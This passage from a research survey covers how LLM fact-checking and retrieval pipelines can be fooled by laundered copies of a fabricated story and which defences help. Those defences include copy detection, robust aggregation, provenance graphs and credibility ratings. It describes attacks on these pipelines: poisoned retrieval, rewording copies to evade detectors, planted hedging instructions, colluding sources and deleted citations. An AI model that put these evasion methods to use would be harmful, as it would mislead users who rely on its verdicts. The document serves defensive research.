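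The closest test is in *GraphEcho* (2026), which studies language-model agents that read evidence arranged as a graph. One condition contains one supporting and one opposing piece of evidence. A second adds four more representations of the same supporting piece, and a third replaces those five representations with five supporting pieces from different origins. Comparing the second and third conditions separates the effect of repetition from that of real corroboration.

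This design would suit argument trees well. The DF-QuAD formula alone shows that the second and third conditions would give identical results if all the supporters had the same scores. The steps before the formula runs still need testing. A search might drop copies, a model might combine them into one argument, or a scorer might rate an unsourced rumour so low that it would take many copies to reverse a verdict. An experiment with real pages and a complete pipeline could measure how often enough copies survive to do so.

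### Objecting to a copy

Argument trees also have features that could protect against laundering. *ARBITRA* (2026), a system that identifies hackers' techniques in security reports, uses DF-QuAD to reject doubtful findings. The paper presents this as a defence against adversarial text, because a finding must accumulate enough support to be kept. A lone fabricated page in Tarnbeck likewise lacks the support to prevail against the record, but copies of the page can supply it.

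A more direct defence is to add the shared origin to the tree as an objection. Suppose the fabricated page and the news item each support the claim with strength 0.5, and an argument that the news item only repeats the fabricated page attacks the news item with strength 0.9. The news item's strength then falls to 0.05, and the claim's falls from 0.525 to about 0.41. Any objection stronger than 0.2 would reverse the verdict here. To reverse it with all six Tarnbeck documents in the tree, the system would need an objection to each of the five descendants, each with a strength above about 0.81.

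The systems described here give the model little help in writing those objections. Freedman and colleagues' prompts include only the statement to be attacked. They leave out the other arguments beside it and the source of every argument, so the model can't detect that the wiki paragraph and the news item repeat the same story. The scoring prompt omits the same information. A developer could add it, but the tree would then depend on a source map produced by another part of the pipeline.

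A final check on the supporting evidence would be simpler. Before *CoVer* (2026) accepts a claim, a model assesses the selected supporting evidence as a whole and rejects it if it only quotes a claim or rumour. This could catch a forum post that begins "residents say", but would be less likely to catch a news item that states the failed test as fact. If the evidence is rejected, the system changes its verdict to refuted, which would be correct for Tarnbeck but wrong for a true claim that only poor sources had reported.

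People can also correct the tree. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the system rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument with faulty reasoning. When a user lowered that argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5, the verdict became correct. The researchers proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's strength. Users can therefore predict the direction of a correction, but an attacker can also plant a supporting argument without any risk of weakening the claim they want to promote.

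In Tarnbeck, a user who recognised the wiki paragraph as a copy and removed it would change little, because the other five pages would keep the claim at 0.63. Bringing it below 0.5 would mean removing five of the six. *Symposium* (2026) proposes shared records for AI systems that do research. These make copies easier to spot by listing each piece of evidence for a statement separately, so that readers can see when two pieces come from the same source. If the tree is open to everyone, however, the attacker can contest it too. Lowering the record's score from 0.7 to 0.4 would let a single fabricated page win.

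Users may also find a wrong explanation convincing. Han and colleagues asked people to judge false claims that ED2D had mistakenly labelled true. Participants judged 59.6% of the claims correctly without any explanation, 42.0% after reading ED2D's debate, 81.2% after reading a professional fact-check, and 68.0% after reading both. Being able to inspect the arguments did not protect these participants, and the debate made the accurate fact-check less effective when they read both.

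## Detecting copies from their text and limiting what each passage can do

A pipeline that merged the fabricated Tarnbeck page with its five descendants beforehand would not need the five separate objections that an argument tree needs to neutralise those descendants. If the pipeline has no record of where each page got the story, it can look for signs of copying in the text. It can also limit how much any one passage can change the verdict when it combines them.

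### Comparing the wording

Near-duplicate detection measures how much wording two texts share. Metales and colleagues cut the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping sequences of five words and used a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = (sequences that appear in both articles) / (sequences that appear in at least one)

Comparing 200,000 articles with one another this way would take about 20 billion comparisons of long lists. MinHash replaces each list with 64 numbers. To produce each number, the program uses a different hash function to turn every sequence in the list into an effectively random number, then keeps the smallest. For each hash function, the probability that two articles have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the share of the 64 numbers that match estimates that similarity. The estimate is typically off by about 0.06 when the true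 similarity is 0.6. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups articles by subsets of these numbers, so that the program compares only articles in the same group.

The detector links articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity is at least 0.6, and joins linked articles into copy chains. It linked 92% of the reprints that the researchers had trimmed the way agency stories are trimmed. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites, so anyone with a small language model can evade it.

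### Comparing the names and figures

A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who investigates separately usually finds new ones. The entity-novelty test uses this difference:

novelty = (items in the later report that are absent from the earlier one) / (all items in the later report)

An item is a distinct name, date, figure or quotation that software finds in the first 2,500 characters of a report. The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty, the share of its items that are missing from the earlier one, is below 0.4. Suppose the Tarnbeck news item contains ten items, eight of them from the fabricated page. Its novelty is 2/10, or 0.2, so the test flags it. If the rewriter adds four invented names and figures, the novelty rises to 6/14, or 0.43, and the news item passes as a separate report.

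The researchers fixed the threshold before they ran the test. The table shows the share of reports flagged at 0.4 and at two other thresholds.

| Later report | Below 0.3 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 (200) | 76% | 91% | 95% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details (200) | 47% | 74% | 86% |
| Newsroom article from the same source (63) | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| Independent report of the same event (100) | 0% | 1% | 5% |

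The test also caught 81% of Llama 3.2's rewrites and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It did worst on ordinary journalism, flagging only 17% of articles that reworked an agency story or a press release. Journalists usually add names and figures when they rework such material. The test therefore detects machine rewrites of a single article much better than it detects shared sources in general.

Comparing the wording works better for these newsroom articles, because some of them keep long passages from their source. Given one such article and one independent report, the wording score ranks the newsroom article as the likelier copy about 90% of the time, compared with 61–63% for tests based on names and figures. A pipeline needs both kinds of test and would still miss many copied articles. If the Tarnbeck journalist reworded the campaign page and added a comment from a local politician, both tests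 might fail to link the article to the page.

The test requires items to match exactly, so a translation that writes names or dates differently can look new. It also doesn't check what a report asserts. If the regulator denied the Tarnbeck story in a statement that repeated its date, figure and witness, the statement could score as a copy. A pipeline that kept only the earliest report in each copy chain would then discard the denial and keep the fabrication.

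### Showing the judge one report per chain

Metales and colleagues tested both detectors on 15,084 real news articles. They inserted a true or false claim after the first line of each article. Each false claim had an origin and ten copies, except in a test of collusion. The judge model received up to ten reports, either all of them or only the earliest from each detected copy chain. Its input included the outlet and the inserted sentence but not the rest of the article, and it gave a new verdict whenever the evidence changed.

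The table shows the share of claims that each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in real reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

These large reductions came from judges that had ignored a note identifying the reports as copies. The novelty test was essential because, without it, the wording detector linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies, and the judge received the same evidence as before.

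Removing copies also made the judges accept fewer true claims. Phi4's acceptance rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, while Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, a loss of nearly a third of the true claims it had accepted before. Llama 3.2 lost more because it relied heavily on repetition, even for true claims. Removing copies has little effect on a judge that already accepts a claim from a single report. In an earlier simulation, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%.

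The result for real reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same wording detector to find those copy chains. The results for rewrites don't have this problem but come from only 20 sets of rewrites, which the researchers reused for many false claims. Inserting the same sentence into every article may also make copies and independent reports look more alike than they would naturally. No test has yet used claims that spread through the news on their own.

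### Why counting chains is not enough

A simpler pipeline could do without the judge model and accept any claim that appears in two separate copy chains. But every copy that the detector misses starts a chain of its own. If the detector recognises each copy with probability 0.92 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies passes as a new source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

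With 20 copies, the chance is 81%, so the attacker gains by publishing more copies, which the detector was supposed to prevent. In the simulation, the two-chain rule accepted 57% of copied lies and every reworded one. It also accepted only half of the true claims, because the researchers assumed that half of them came from a single source. When they raised that share to 80%, the rule accepted 22% of true claims. Requiring three reports instead of two chains did even worse, accepting every copied lie and only a quarter of true claims.

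Whether a rewritten article escapes detection seems to depend mostly on the original article. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If those errors were independent, at least one rewrite would have escaped in 46% of the sets, but this happened in only 15%. This pattern helps against an attacker who publishes rewrites without checking them, but an attacker could also run the same test first and publish only the rewrites that pass. The researchers did not try this.

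### Inferring copying from shared errors

Research on combining databases offers another way to detect copying, which is to look for shared mistakes. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) considers websites that list the same kind of facts, such as bookshops that list each book's authors. Two accurate sites often agree because there is only one right answer, but there are many wrong ones, so sites that work separately rarely make the same mistake.

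Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two sites are each wrong on 20% of items, that every item has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copying site takes 80% of its entries from the other.

| What the two sites list | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | Multiplied by 40 |
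| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | Multiplied by 0.2 |

If the odds of copying start at 1 to 100, two shared errors raise them to about 16 to 1, but two shared true statements barely change them.

The program has to work out which values are false. It starts with a vote among the sites, estimates which sites copy, gives copied votes less weight and reruns the vote, repeating these steps until the results settle. It can go wrong if copies win the first vote, because it then treats the errors they share as true values.

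The method also needs many facts per site. The Tarnbeck campaign page has published one story, so it has no record of errors to compare. The method would suit the Pravda network better, since its sites have published millions of articles and fact-checkers have already exposed some of the false stories. For a single story, a shared invented figure such as 31 micrograms can also be evidence of copying once the fact-checker knows it is false. Metales and colleagues suggest shared errors as a further signal but did not test them.

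### Isolating passages and voting

Robust aggregation is meant to stop a few false passages from deciding the answer even if they are retrieved. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, the first such method with a mathematical guarantee for generated text. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a planted passage can directly corrupt only one answer. A program then combines the answers.

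For multiple-choice questions, the defense gives each passage one vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can plant one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. If one option leads by more than one vote among the nine remaining genuine passages, the planted passage can't change the result, whatever it contains. With several planted passages, the lead among the genuine ones has to exceed the number planted.

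Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest". One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

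The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy against every possible attack, including one by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. With one planted passage among ten, Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer at least 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For short free-text answers, the guaranteed share was between 26% and 38%, depending on the model, the questions and the version. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case. Planted false passages succeeded on 37–80% of short-answer questions without the defence and on 3–15% with it.

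The keyword version is weak against even a small number of copies. In the short-answer settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. When all ten passages yield an answer, two copies are enough to get a false keyword through. The final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so it doesn't show that the true one appeared more often.

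### Filtering the passages first

Later systems try to remove bad passages before the model writes its answer. *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the passages into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously dense group, assuming that poisoned texts from one generator resemble one another. It then combines the remaining passages with information the model learned in training. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) makes a similar assumption and removes documents too close to the centre of their group.

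A filter of this kind weakened Fact2Fiction, but it removes all of the similar passages, whereas copy detection keeps one. If ten newspapers printed the regulator's statement on Tarnbeck, their articles would form the densest group, and the filter could remove the best evidence. An attacker could cause this by republishing the statement. The filter would also miss a single planted page, because there would be no similar passages to group it with.

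Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, call it unrealistic to assume that malicious documents form a separate group, since attackers will try to make them resemble genuine ones. Their own system looks for contradictions instead:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
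3. A program finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads only that set and writes the final answer.

If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest set consists of exactly the genuine documents. For a model that does make mistakes, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a malicious document getting into the set shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. This proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, and that the model's errors are infrequent enough and independent across pairs.

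The system did well in tests with one false document among ten. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 100 questions about recent news fell from 77% to 45% when the false document ranked first. With the filter, it fell from 76% to 70%.

An attacker can also avoid an open contradiction. Shen and colleagues planted instructions that made the model answer "A or B", where A was the true answer and B the false one. The contradiction model rarely detected a contradiction, and in a version for larger collections, the share of questions for which the top-ranked malicious document passed the filter rose from 61% to 72%. Accuracy did not fall, because the vaguer answer was also less misleading. A false news report might both avoid an open contradiction and mislead the model, as the ADMIT passage about Amsterdam did by including part of the truth.

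### When the attacker's story is the majority

All these guarantees assume that false passages are a minority. Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can answer reliably from passages unless the useful genuine ones outnumber the malicious ones. They consider it realistic to assume few malicious passages because an attacker is unlikely to take over every top-ranked website. Shen and colleagues similarly rely on search engines' defences against manipulated rankings.

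Laundering gets around the guarantee, which limits how many passages carry the false claim. The attacker controls only the first of these passages, and newspapers, wikis and forums may supply the rest in good faith. Their pages already rank well in search engines without manipulation.

In Tarnbeck, ReliabilityRAG would make matters worse. Six false documents state that the lead test failed, and the regulator's record contradicts them. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, so it would remove the record before the model writes its answer. No document contradicts the story of a cover-up, so the system would remove nothing. Voting fails in the same way. RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy was zero when five of ten passages were malicious, and a similar majority vote made the ADMIT attack more successful.

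Fewer genuine passages can help outvote a false one than the guarantees suggest, because some don't address the question. Shen and colleagues found that only 19–31% of the documents from their Google searches contained the true answer word for word. In ten results, two or three useful documents might therefore have to outvote the planted ones.

The test of larger attacks replaced the documents that lacked the answer with GPT-4o's rewordings of documents that contained it, so most of the clean documents were rewordings of a few sources. When four of ten documents carried planted instructions, the system kept about 52% accuracy on the news questions, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. But a real search on an obscure claim would seldom return a majority of clean documents that contain the answer.

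Giving more weight to higher-ranked documents can also help an attacker. For collections of 50 documents, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs, answers the question from each pair and then looks for contradictions among the answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. Even if the contradiction model is perfect, the proof requires more than half of the pairs to be free of malicious documents, so these documents must hold less than about 29% of the total weight. Four malicious copies in the top four places would hold 35%, although they make up 8% of the documents.

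Merging copies first would fix much of this. If a detector joined the six Tarnbeck documents into one chain, the vote would be one against one, and ReliabilityRAG would choose whichever document ranked higher. Ranking is still a poor way to decide between a campaign page and a regulator, but the copies would no longer determine the result. No tests of these systems combined the two defences.

### Searching several knowledge sources

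A pipeline can also avoid relying on one search engine. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) and Google for both the claim and its negation. The system removes overlapping sentences and gives the merged evidence to a language model. It also reports the model's confidence based on each source's evidence alone, so users can see when the sources disagree.

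Searching for a claim's negation is useful against planted evidence. The query "the Tarnbeck authority did not hide a failed test" might find the official record when a query about a cover-up finds only the rumour. In Biswas and Uzuner's tests, adding the negation usually raised accuracy slightly.

Merging the sources had mixed results. The table compares the merged evidence with Google alone for Llama 3.1 405B.

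| Claims | Google alone | All three sources merged |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (mixed subjects) | 44.4% | 57.4% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| LIAR (political statements) | 41.5% | 32.0% |

Merging lowered accuracy on LIAR for all five models, by 9 to 12 points. A source with little information about a subject can evidently add more noise than evidence, and PubMed, for example, would have nothing about Tarnbeck.

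The tests of this system included no attacks, so they don't show whether using several sources makes it harder to poison. Wikipedia and Google aren't independent sources, since a Google search can return the news item that the Wikipedia paragraph cites. Biswas and Uzuner found that the model was most confident when the sources agreed, so a laundered story that appears in both could raise the system's reported confidence.

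The system removes duplicates by comparing the sentences from the two searches within each source, so it would not link a news item on Google to a reworded paragraph on Wikipedia. Taken literally, its formula also drops every sentence that both searches found, instead of keeping one copy. A claim and its negation share most of their words, so the dropped sentences could include the most relevant ones.

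### Sources that agree to lie

Copy detection cannot help against collusion. Suppose the person behind the Tarnbeck campaign page asks a friend to publish a separate account on another site, with a different witness, a different date and a lead level of 28 micrograms. The wording differs, most of the names and figures are new, and the two accounts share no precise error, so there is no copying to detect.

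Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting the same false claim into pairs of independent reports of the same event. Phi4 accepted 62% of these claims when it saw all reports and 61% when it saw one per copy chain. Llama 3.2 accepted 30% either way. The rule that required two copy chains accepted 99% of the claims, because two colluding sources satisfy it.

A more aggressive detector would help only a little. When the simulated detector's rate of wrongly merging separate chains was raised from 5% to 30%, Phi4 accepted fewer colluding lies (48%, down from 58%) but also fewer true claims (42%, down from 49%). The detector was merging colluders by chance, along with honest witnesses.

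Robust aggregation applies to collusion because its guarantees don't depend on whether the false passages copy one another. If two of ten passages come from colluding sites, they lose the vote as long as enough of the other eight contain the truth. For a local rumour, the regulator's record may be the only passage that does, and the two sites would outvote it. To discover the collusion, a fact-checker would need information from outside the articles, such as who owns the two sites and when each account appeared.

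## Recording where evidence came from

Information from outside the articles can expose copying as well as collusion. If the Tarnbeck newspaper's files list the campaign page as its source, a fact-checker with access to them can identify the copy without comparing wording. Provenance is the record of where evidence came from and how people or programs changed it along the way. With complete provenance, a fact-checker could count how many origins the evidence has instead of how many pages it appears on.

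### Documents, derivations and origins

A provenance graph is a map of such records. Each document or derived text is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second took content from the first. An origin is a node with no incoming arrows. The graph has no loops because each node is one fixed version of a text and can draw only on versions that already existed. If the newspaper and the wiki cite each other, the graph has separate nodes for their earlier and later versions, and following the arrows backwards still leads to the campaign page.

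*Stored Is Not Supported*, by Jun He and Deying Yu, defines independence on such a graph. The origins of a document are all the accepted origins among the document itself and everything it derives from, directly or through others. The rule is then:

two documents are independent if each has at least one accepted origin and they have none in common

Whoever runs the system sets a policy on which origins to accept. The table applies the rule to Tarnbeck, first with complete records and then after someone has deleted the wiki paragraph's citation.

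| Document | Origin with complete records | Origin with the wiki citation missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated page | Fabricated page | Fabricated page |
| News item | Fabricated page | Fabricated page |
| Translation | Fabricated page | Fabricated page |
| Wiki paragraph | Fabricated page | Wiki paragraph |
| Forum summary | Fabricated page | Fabricated page |
| AI-written digest | Fabricated page | Fabricated page |
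| Official record | Official record | Official record |

With complete records, the story has only one source, an anonymous campaign page. If the policy excludes such pages as origins, the story has no accepted source, and none of the six documents counts as independent support.

Without its citation, the wiki paragraph has no arrow leading into it and becomes an origin. The false story then gains a second source unless the policy rejects wiki pages as origins, in which case the paragraph adds nothing. The rule by itself therefore doesn't protect against a missing citation.

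How much damage a missing citation does depends on the other evidence. With the reliabilities assumed earlier (65% for a web document and 95% for the regulator), one missing citation makes a copy look like a second source and raises the probability that the lead test failed from 9% to 15%. Four of the five descendants would have to lack citations before the false story outweighed the record. No record contradicts the cover-up, so one missing citation raises its probability from 65% to 78%.

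The rule can also be too strict. If the Tarnbeck journalist reworded the campaign page and also phoned the laboratory, the news item would have two origins. It would share one of them with the other copies, so it would not count as independent under the rule, despite the phone call. A denial from the regulator that quoted the campaign page would have the same problem. Giving each statement, rather than each article, its own node would keep the new reporting separate from the copied material.

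He and Yu wrote the rule for a different purpose, to control what an AI agent may state about itself and its user. They tested the system on 24 hand-written cases. It blocked all 19 unsupported statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a rule that checked only source labels let through 18 of the unsupported statements. The test involved no language model, and the test program didn't trace full provenance graphs. The results therefore show that the system's checks work as written on those cases, but give little evidence of how well the independence rule would work on web pages.

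### What a pipeline can record about its own work

The part of the graph inside the pipeline is the easiest to build, because the developer's software creates every node. The software can store the text and address of each page, link each chunk to its page, link each summary to the chunks the model read, and link each answer about a sub-claim to the summaries it used. Three chunks of the campaign page then lead back to one node, and so do two sub-answers based on that page, however differently the model worded them. The software can keep these links outside the prompt, so it can attach a page's address to a summary afterwards even if the summarising model never received the address.

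*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that even a model told only to paraphrase may add something from its training. The summary then has two sources, and the model's contribution is hard to inspect. *Stored Is Not Supported* limits the harm by labelling each node with a role. Unverified web pages and a model's guesses stay labelled as such, and nothing derived from them can later be treated as a direct observation or an authenticated report. If an agent noted in its first search round that reports mention a failed test in Tarnbeck, the note would still be marked as unverified when the agent read it in a later round.

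Giving a judge model the original texts doesn't replace the need for records of where evidence came from. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* reports an experiment in which agents read a shared feed. More than half still accepted a rumour after a majority vote, and review by a judge with access to the original material didn't bring acceptance below half either. The paper suggests that each summary should list the fragments that support it and mark any connection an agent added. Later agents could then tell a repeated interpretation from new support.

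### A gate that counts each origin once

Santos-Grueiro's July 2026 work on analysing suspicious programs provides the clearest measurement of what such records can do. He compared his simple checking rule, which counts records, with a second rule called the Provenance Gate. The gate groups records that come from the same place in the program or have a recorded common ancestor, counts each group once, and then applies the same requirements as the simple rule.

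| Experiment | False claims accepted, counting records | False claims accepted, counting groups | Supported claims kept by both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new programs, two models | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 16 programs, three analysis tools, two models | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Both rules judged the same drafts, so the grouping alone accounts for the difference. The grouping was dependable because the table of origins sat outside the language model, where text planted in the program could not alter it, and because fixed code wrote the final report, which kept rejected claims from reappearing as findings.

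A fact-checker could build this gate for its own chunks and summaries almost as described, and it would merge three chunks of the campaign page into one group. But Santos-Grueiro's tools had access to a complete program and recorded where in it each piece of text came from. No tool keeps such records for the web, so the gate would still count the news item and the wiki paragraph as two groups unless something else connected them. Santos-Grueiro also cautions that grouping known duplicates does not prove the remaining groups independent.

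### Discounting related evidence

Counting each origin once gives no credit for a second report that adds some information of its own. *Split the Labor* (2026), which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* discusses, reduces the weight of related reports instead. It puts sources with a shared origin into a block and multiplies the weight of each one by

1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of sources in the block and ρ is the correlation between them. Together, the m sources have the weight given by the formula for the effective number of reports.

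If the six false Tarnbeck documents form one block and the correlation ρ is 0.5, each has a weight of 0.29 and together they count as 1.7 reports. The probability that the test failed is then 13%. It is 19% if ρ is 0.3 and 9% if ρ is 1, so a poor estimate of ρ does not change the verdict. Grouping the documents incorrectly can change it. If missing credits split the six documents into one block of two and four blocks of one, the probability rises to 59% at a ρ of 0.5.

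The experiment with memos about invented companies gave a similar result. One program had a record of which readings shared a memo, but assumed that the model misread the memo differently each time. Its 95% range contained the true revenue in 85% to 94% of cases, compared with as few as 26.3% when a program treated all readings as independent. Recording which readings shared a memo therefore provided most, but not all, of the correction.

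A pipeline can also test for dependence by experiment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for groups of agents in which one early, confident mistake may have spread to the rest. The method intervenes in the agents' exchange, treats any vote that changes as derivative, and gives it less weight. Developers can do this with their own agents, for instance by rerunning them without the campaign page, but they cannot use it to test whether the newspaper relied on that page.

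*Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) criticizes most methods for removing redundant evidence for relying on similarity or provenance instead of estimating the effective number of independent sources. For web evidence, that estimate would itself require information about which sources drew on others.

### Inferring ancestry on the web

When copying happens outside its own software, a fact-checker has to infer who copied whom from credit lines, links, dates and the texts themselves, all of which can mislead. A newspaper may link to a page it is rebutting. Two similar articles may both follow a press release, so the earlier one may not be the source of the later one. Editors often cut agency credits when they trim a story.

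*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* tested how badly inferring a shared source from similarity can fail. For each of 200 invented companies, a language model read either one memo four times or four separate memos once each. After each reading, it estimated the company's revenue and explained its estimate. A program then replaced the explanations with standard texts, which used similar vocabulary in some cases and different vocabulary in others, but left the estimates unchanged. A detector grouped the four resulting reports by the similarity of their explanations.

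The detector should have found one group when the reports came from one memo and four when they came from four. But moving from one memo to four raised the average number of groups by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change, while changing the vocabulary raised it by 1.43. At the paper's threshold, which was tuned on other companies, the detector merged 62% of report pairs from different memos when their explanations were alike, and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their explanations differed. No threshold would have helped, because at every setting at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

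This test was deliberately hard. The standard texts described the task in general terms, without the specific details that could reveal a shared source, such as the invented figure of 31 micrograms in Tarnbeck. Real articles contain more clues, and Metales and colleagues got much better results in their tests on news articles. But the experiment shows that wrong merging and wrong splitting can both be severe in the same system. If ten laboratories measured Tarnbeck's water separately and published their results on the same standard form, a detector of this kind could merge them and discard nearly all the corroboration.

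### What signed credentials prove

Publishers can remove some of this guesswork by attaching a record of where their material came from. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A camera, an editing program or a publisher adds a statement about a file, for example that the camera took the picture or the program cropped it, and signs the statement with a cryptographic key. The signature is tied to the file's contents, so it no longer matches if someone later changes the file or the statement.

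A valid credential shows whose key signed the statement and which edits the signer declared, but not that the content is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence about images and videos, notes that a valid record can document how a file passed from hand to hand without establishing that the pictured event took place. A genuine record may also omit the disputed step. The person behind the Tarnbeck campaign could sign the fabricated page with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

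A credential also doesn't show that two sources are independent. The newspaper and the wiki could each sign their own text, and the two signatures would make them look more separate than they are. Credentials are better at revealing dependence, since a C2PA record can list the earlier files that went into a new one. Two pictures whose records list the same source file are not separate evidence, though pictures whose records list no common file may still share one that nobody declared.

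Credentials also have to survive changes to the file. Jia and colleagues propose measuring a signal's durability as the probability that a verifier can still recover it after the changes a file is likely to undergo. They discuss pictures and video, where ordinary editing and republication can already remove a record. The problem is worse for text. When a journalist rewords a page, the old signature doesn't apply to the new text, and most laundering of text involves rewording. Signatures would be more useful on the regulator's own publications, because they would let a fact-checker confirm that a republished table of measurements is unchanged.

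### Credible outlets and borrowed stories

A fact-checker can also consult the publisher's reputation. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, using claims for which Google had returned both supporting and opposing pages. One was the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that Pogba had quit, while the BBC carried Pogba's statement that such reports were "total fake". In this case, preferring the more credible outlet leads to the right verdict.

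The researchers started from 3,180 fact-checked claims and kept 611 for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. They used outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check at different stages of the pipeline. About 80% of the claims were false, so a system that rejected every claim would have been right about 80% of the time. The table therefore shows the macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives true and false claims equal weight. In each case the model answered without reasoning step by step.

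| How the pipeline used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Dropped pages from outlets with low credibility | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Ranked passages by relevance plus credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Showed the judge model each outlet's background | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Showing the judge model the source background helped a little, but ranking passages by credibility made the results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a written description of an outlet to one number loses information. They also warn that dropping distrusted pages can remove material the model needs to recognise misinformation.

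The benefit is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a ten-point improvement for Llama 3.1, but the model's best score in the results rose only from 68.5 without backgrounds to 69.3 with them. Across three models and two versions of the collection, the best method with backgrounds scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than the best method without them.

Many outlets, including most local papers, have no rating. Schlichtkrull's *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) has a language model write a background check instead. In Ge and colleagues' version, the model searches for information about the publisher, earlier ratings and any history of misinformation, then summarises what it finds. Schlichtkrull had tested the checks on only 20 claims. In Ge and colleagues' larger study, adding them brought no clear advantage over Media Bias/Fact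 Check's ratings alone. Human annotators also misjudged many sources, rating as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading ones that the site had marked as unreliable.

A more basic weakness of credibility checks against laundering is that they rate the outlet and not how a story reached it. The Tarnbeck newspaper may have an excellent reputation and still have reworded the campaign page. Suppose a fact-checker gives the campaign page no weight but assumes that the newspaper is right 80% of the time. The news item would then raise the probability of a cover-up from 50% to 80%, although it contains nothing beyond what was on the campaign page. Checking credibility without ancestry can therefore make laundering more rewarding, because moving a story to a better outlet increases its weight.

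The fact-checker should still give the newspaper's reputation some weight if its editors verify stories before printing them, but it needs to check whether they verified this one. Even the Mehr article reports the Pogba story second-hand, and a rating of Mehr does not cover the earlier report it relied on.

### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

Suppose the pipeline has accepted the cover-up story, and the water authority then proves that the campaign page is fabricated. With a complete provenance graph, a developer can follow the arrows backwards from the verdict through the sub-answers and summaries to the page. The developer can then follow them forwards from the page to find every other summary, stored note and verdict that needs correcting. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recommends recording supporting fragments partly for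 this reason, and He and Yu's system is designed to invalidate whatever depends on a withdrawn source.

The trace is only as complete as the records. If the wiki paragraph has lost its citation, the backward search stops there, and the developer may conclude that the wiki invented the story. He and Yu require an explicit marker wherever a known source is no longer available, which at least shows where the trace ends, but nobody can mark a source they didn't know about.

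A trace also shows only which texts the model received, and some of them may not have influenced the verdict. A developer can test a page's influence by removing it and running the pipeline again, but the test can fail if copies of the page remain. In the argument tree with all six Tarnbeck documents, removing the wiki paragraph alone left the claim well above the threshold for acceptance. Removing any of the other five alone would give the same result, so each page would look harmless. The developer has to remove all the pages with a common origin together, which again requires the provenance graph. Neither work measured how often tracing leads to the planted text.

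### Ancestry that is false, private or unknown

Publishers who know that independent evidence counts for more have a reason to hide their sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes this incentive and leaves open the problem of designing a system in which nobody gains by misreporting provenance. Until such a system exists, fact-checkers who count pages of unknown origin as independent reward anyone who deletes a credit line, but counting those pages as related penalises a resident who saw something happen and wrote about it without links.

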